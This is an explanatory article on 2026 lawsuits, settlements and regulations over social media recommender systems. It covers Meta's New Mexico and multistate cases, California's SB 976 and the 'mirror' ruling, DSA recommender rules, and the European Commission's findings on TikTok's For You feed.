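### Liability in Los Angeles and New Mexico

A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent for designing addictive features in Instagram and YouTube that harmed a California woman's mental health, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). A jury in such a case can award damages, but it can't order a company to change how it ranks posts, and other juries can reach different verdicts.

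On 10 August, a federal appeals court denied the platforms' appeal in thousands of similar lawsuits, which can now proceed and may well reach other juries (CBS News, *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*). The companies had claimed immunity under Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. The ruling doesn't decide whether the lawsuits' claims are true.

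The New Mexico case was more closely related to ranking. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023, and in March 2026 a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard three weeks of testimony, without a jury, on whether the platforms were also a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers things like polluted waterways and blocked roads. Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to air or water, and that young people in the state also use other platforms (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*).

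Biedscheid ruled against Meta and ordered it to pay another $567 million. He wrote that its platforms create a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. He was criticising the objective itself, but his remedies do not require Meta to change it. Meta must limit New Mexico users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and show them warnings. Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) notes that Meta has no deadline for introducing these measures.

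The order doesn't require Meta to change its recommendations, endless scroll or autoplay. Biedscheid repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech as reasons he could not order such changes, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Yet Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, a commentary by lawyers, cites the same decision to support the view that Section 230 does not protect a platform's design, algorithms and engagement features. Both accounts could be right if the judge thought he could hold Meta liable for how its platforms work but could not dictate what they recommend. If a court can award money but can't order a different ranking, the company can decide whether changing the ranking would cost less than paying again.

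### What Meta agreed to change

On 26 August, Meta settled a federal lawsuit in which states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding the risks. It will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to Texas Public Radio's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Reports differ on how many states are involved. Deese's *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (2026) puts the number at 29, while News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) counts 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories.

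Most of the changes concern time and design. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Facebook and Instagram will stop showing like counts on minors' posts and will silence notifications at night and during school hours by default. An independent auditor will check what Meta does and can report to the states' attorneys general.

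The settlement also lets young users choose a feed that doesn't use an algorithm to target them. Few may choose it, just as few people hid like counts when Meta gave them that option. None of the changes that Texas Public Radio lists alters the ranking for teenagers who keep the personalised feed.

Some terms depend on Meta's competitors. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar measures, the default limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more. This makes commercial sense, because a teenager who reaches her limit on Instagram can otherwise switch to TikTok, and the states would not have reduced her total viewing time.

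### California's law and the "mirror" ruling

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without verifiable parental consent. Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, describes these feeds as personalised streams built from a user's past behaviour. The law also sets a default limit of one hour a day, and by 2027 platforms must assess whether each user is a minor.

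The definition doesn't depend on what the feed optimises. In *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, a hostile commentary published on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) complains that the definition covers practically any recommendation system with some personalisation. If so, a feed that used a teenager's behaviour to rank videos by whether she would later call them worth her time would count as addictive, but an unpersonalised list of the most sensational videos in the country would not.

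Meta, Google and TikTok asked a federal court to suspend the law while they challenged it. They argued that curating a feed is a form of speech, and relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's content moderation choices as protected expression. On 5 August, Judge Edward Davila refused because he thought they were unlikely to win on this point.

Davila accepted that moderation can be expressive, since a platform that bans videos about self-harm is making a value judgement. But he described a personalised feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He reasoned that a platform promotes cat videos to a user because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors approve of cats.

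His description fits feature weights, which the model learns, better than behaviour weights, which people usually set. When Facebook changed its weights in 2018 to favour exchanges between people, it was arguably expressing an opinion about what a social network is for. Mondaq notes that Davila did not focus on the many steps and factors that make up an algorithm. He might have ruled the same way if he had, because a preference for replies over likes concerns how people behave, not what they say in a post.

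Position bias also makes the feed an inaccurate reflection of users' preferences, but this may not help the companies argue that the feed expresses a message of their own, since no one intended the distortion.

Masnick objects, with some justification, that the ruling protects a platform when it blocks speech but not when it recommends speech. A newspaper editor who puts a murder on the front page because murders sell copies is also predicting what readers want, and few people would deny that her front page is speech. The best answer is probably that the editor has read and chosen the story, while no one at the platform has seen most of what its system recommends. But by that reasoning, a company would have less protection the more of its editing it automated, and courts may not want to go that far.

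Section 230 protects platforms from liability for other people's speech, while the First Amendment protects their own. The more they insist that a feed is their own expression, the weaker their claim to Section 230 immunity for it becomes. Lawyers had expected that a platform denied immunity for its algorithm could at least claim that the algorithm was speech. Davila's ruling casts doubt on that, so platforms could end up with neither protection.

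The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, makes a different argument based on teenagers' rights. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) sets out its position that the law stops young people from receiving recommended posts by other users unless their parents agree. The mirror comparison doesn't address this objection, because a reader can have a right to receive speech even if the system that delivers it expresses nothing. A defender of the law could reply that teenagers can still search for any post or follow its author, so the law removes only one way of receiving it. That reply is weaker for teenagers who don't know what to search for.

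Courts have mostly sided with California so far. The federal appeals court that covers the state upheld SB 976 in September 2025, according to *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson advises an organisation that supports such laws. *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* (Field, 2026) reports that on 21 August 2026 a judge again refused to block the law. These rulings settle whether the law can operate while the case continues, and the companies could still win the case.

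In March 2026, however, the appeals court agreed that part of another Californian law, this one on children's privacy, was too vague. The provision banned using children's data in ways "materially detrimental" to them, and companies could not tell whether that covered lost sleep or hurt feelings. A law requiring platforms to rank in children's best interests would probably be too vague for the same reason. This helps to explain why legislators choose rules that are easier to state, such as a one-hour daily limit or a ban on personalisation, even though those rules match the harm less closely.

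### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and any options users have to change them, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

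These disclosures can be quite general. According to the law firm Freshfields, platforms must explain the relative importance of the parameters but need not list every one or say how they weight each. A platform could therefore disclose that replies matter more than likes without revealing whether a reply counts twice or fifty times as much.

Article 38 requires only very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that is "not based on profiling" (quoted in DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*). This version can't use personal data to work out what a particular user is like. A list of the newest or most popular videos would qualify. Unlike SB 976, the article covers adults as well as children, but it lets platforms keep the personalised feed as the default.

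The largest platforms must also assess the systemic risks their services create, including through recommender systems, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. This duty gives regulators the most scope to challenge a ranking objective, because a platform can publish its parameters and offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, yet still fail to deal with the harm its main feed causes.

### The Commission's findings on TikTok

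The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, opened an investigation into TikTok in February 2024. Its first preliminary findings of 2026 mainly concerned features that keep people scrolling. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system". The Commission thought TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

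The November findings concern what TikTok's For You feed recommends. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed shows them, and the Commission considers this harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). It calls the result a "rabbit hole", by which it means repetition. Critics of YouTube used the term for a path to ever more extreme videos, so the evidence against such paths on YouTube does little to weaken the Commission's claim.

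*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as far as officials knew, the action against TikTok was the first enforcement anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The officials had analysed around 20,000 videos and obtained internal documents, but said they didn't need the exact algorithm. That is reasonable for showing what the feed recommends, but it is harder to show that the repetition makes people unwell. The Commission has kept its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok can examine the evidence, but outsiders can't yet judge how strong it is.

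The Commission also found TikTok's remedies ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. TikTok had tried other changes to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, a control group of about 10 percent of users did not get them. American senators demanded answers in August because the group had included a 16-year-old boy who took his own life in 2022. Nobody can know whether the changes would have helped him, but the case shows the risk of withholding a safety measure from some users to test it.

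The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want and to stop relying on viewing time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026). NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* describes the second change more cautiously, as something TikTok should potentially do. Ending the reliance on viewing time would be a large change, because the system would have to learn mainly from likes, comments, shares and stated preferences, which are much rarer. It would no longer recommend more videos like one a user disliked but watched for a long time. It would also have less data on the many users who never give explicit feedback.

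TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented its platform's architecture, and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok can contest the evidence and propose changes before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6 percent of annual revenue. ByteDance reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, 6 percent of which would be about $11 billion.

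### Lawful speech or product design?

The main objection to all these measures is that they punish companies for selecting lawful speech. This objection arises clearly in the TikTok case, because investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as ones about what someone eats in a day. If a user keeps watching lawful videos of one kind, a critic can fairly ask why a regulator should decide that she has seen enough.

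The Commission replies that it is not asking TikTok to remove anything. Officials say that such videos may be harmless one at a time but damaging in a chain of hundreds, and that the product creates this chain, which no creator made and most users didn't ask for. On this view, limiting repetition reduces how many such videos a user sees in succession without banning any of them.

This reply works best for rules that would apply in the same way whatever the videos were about, such as a limit on endless scroll or a ban on using viewing time. It works less well for the Commission's concern about repetition, which depends on the subject. A hundred tennis videos in a row would presumably not have led to an investigation, so someone has to decide which subjects are dangerous to repeat. SB 976 avoids that decision by covering every personalised feed, but it then restricts tennis videos as well as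 those about dieting. To target the harm more precisely, regulators would have to pay more attention to what people say.

A rule about signals may avoid this problem. EU guidelines on protecting minors already distinguish clicks and scrolling from explicit input such as survey answers, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls a first for a regulatory framework. The proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. This rule doesn't mention any subject, so it is easier to defend as product regulation. But the word "solely" would let a platform comply by adding one predicted survey answer to its ranking score with a tiny weight, and children would see almost the same feed as before.
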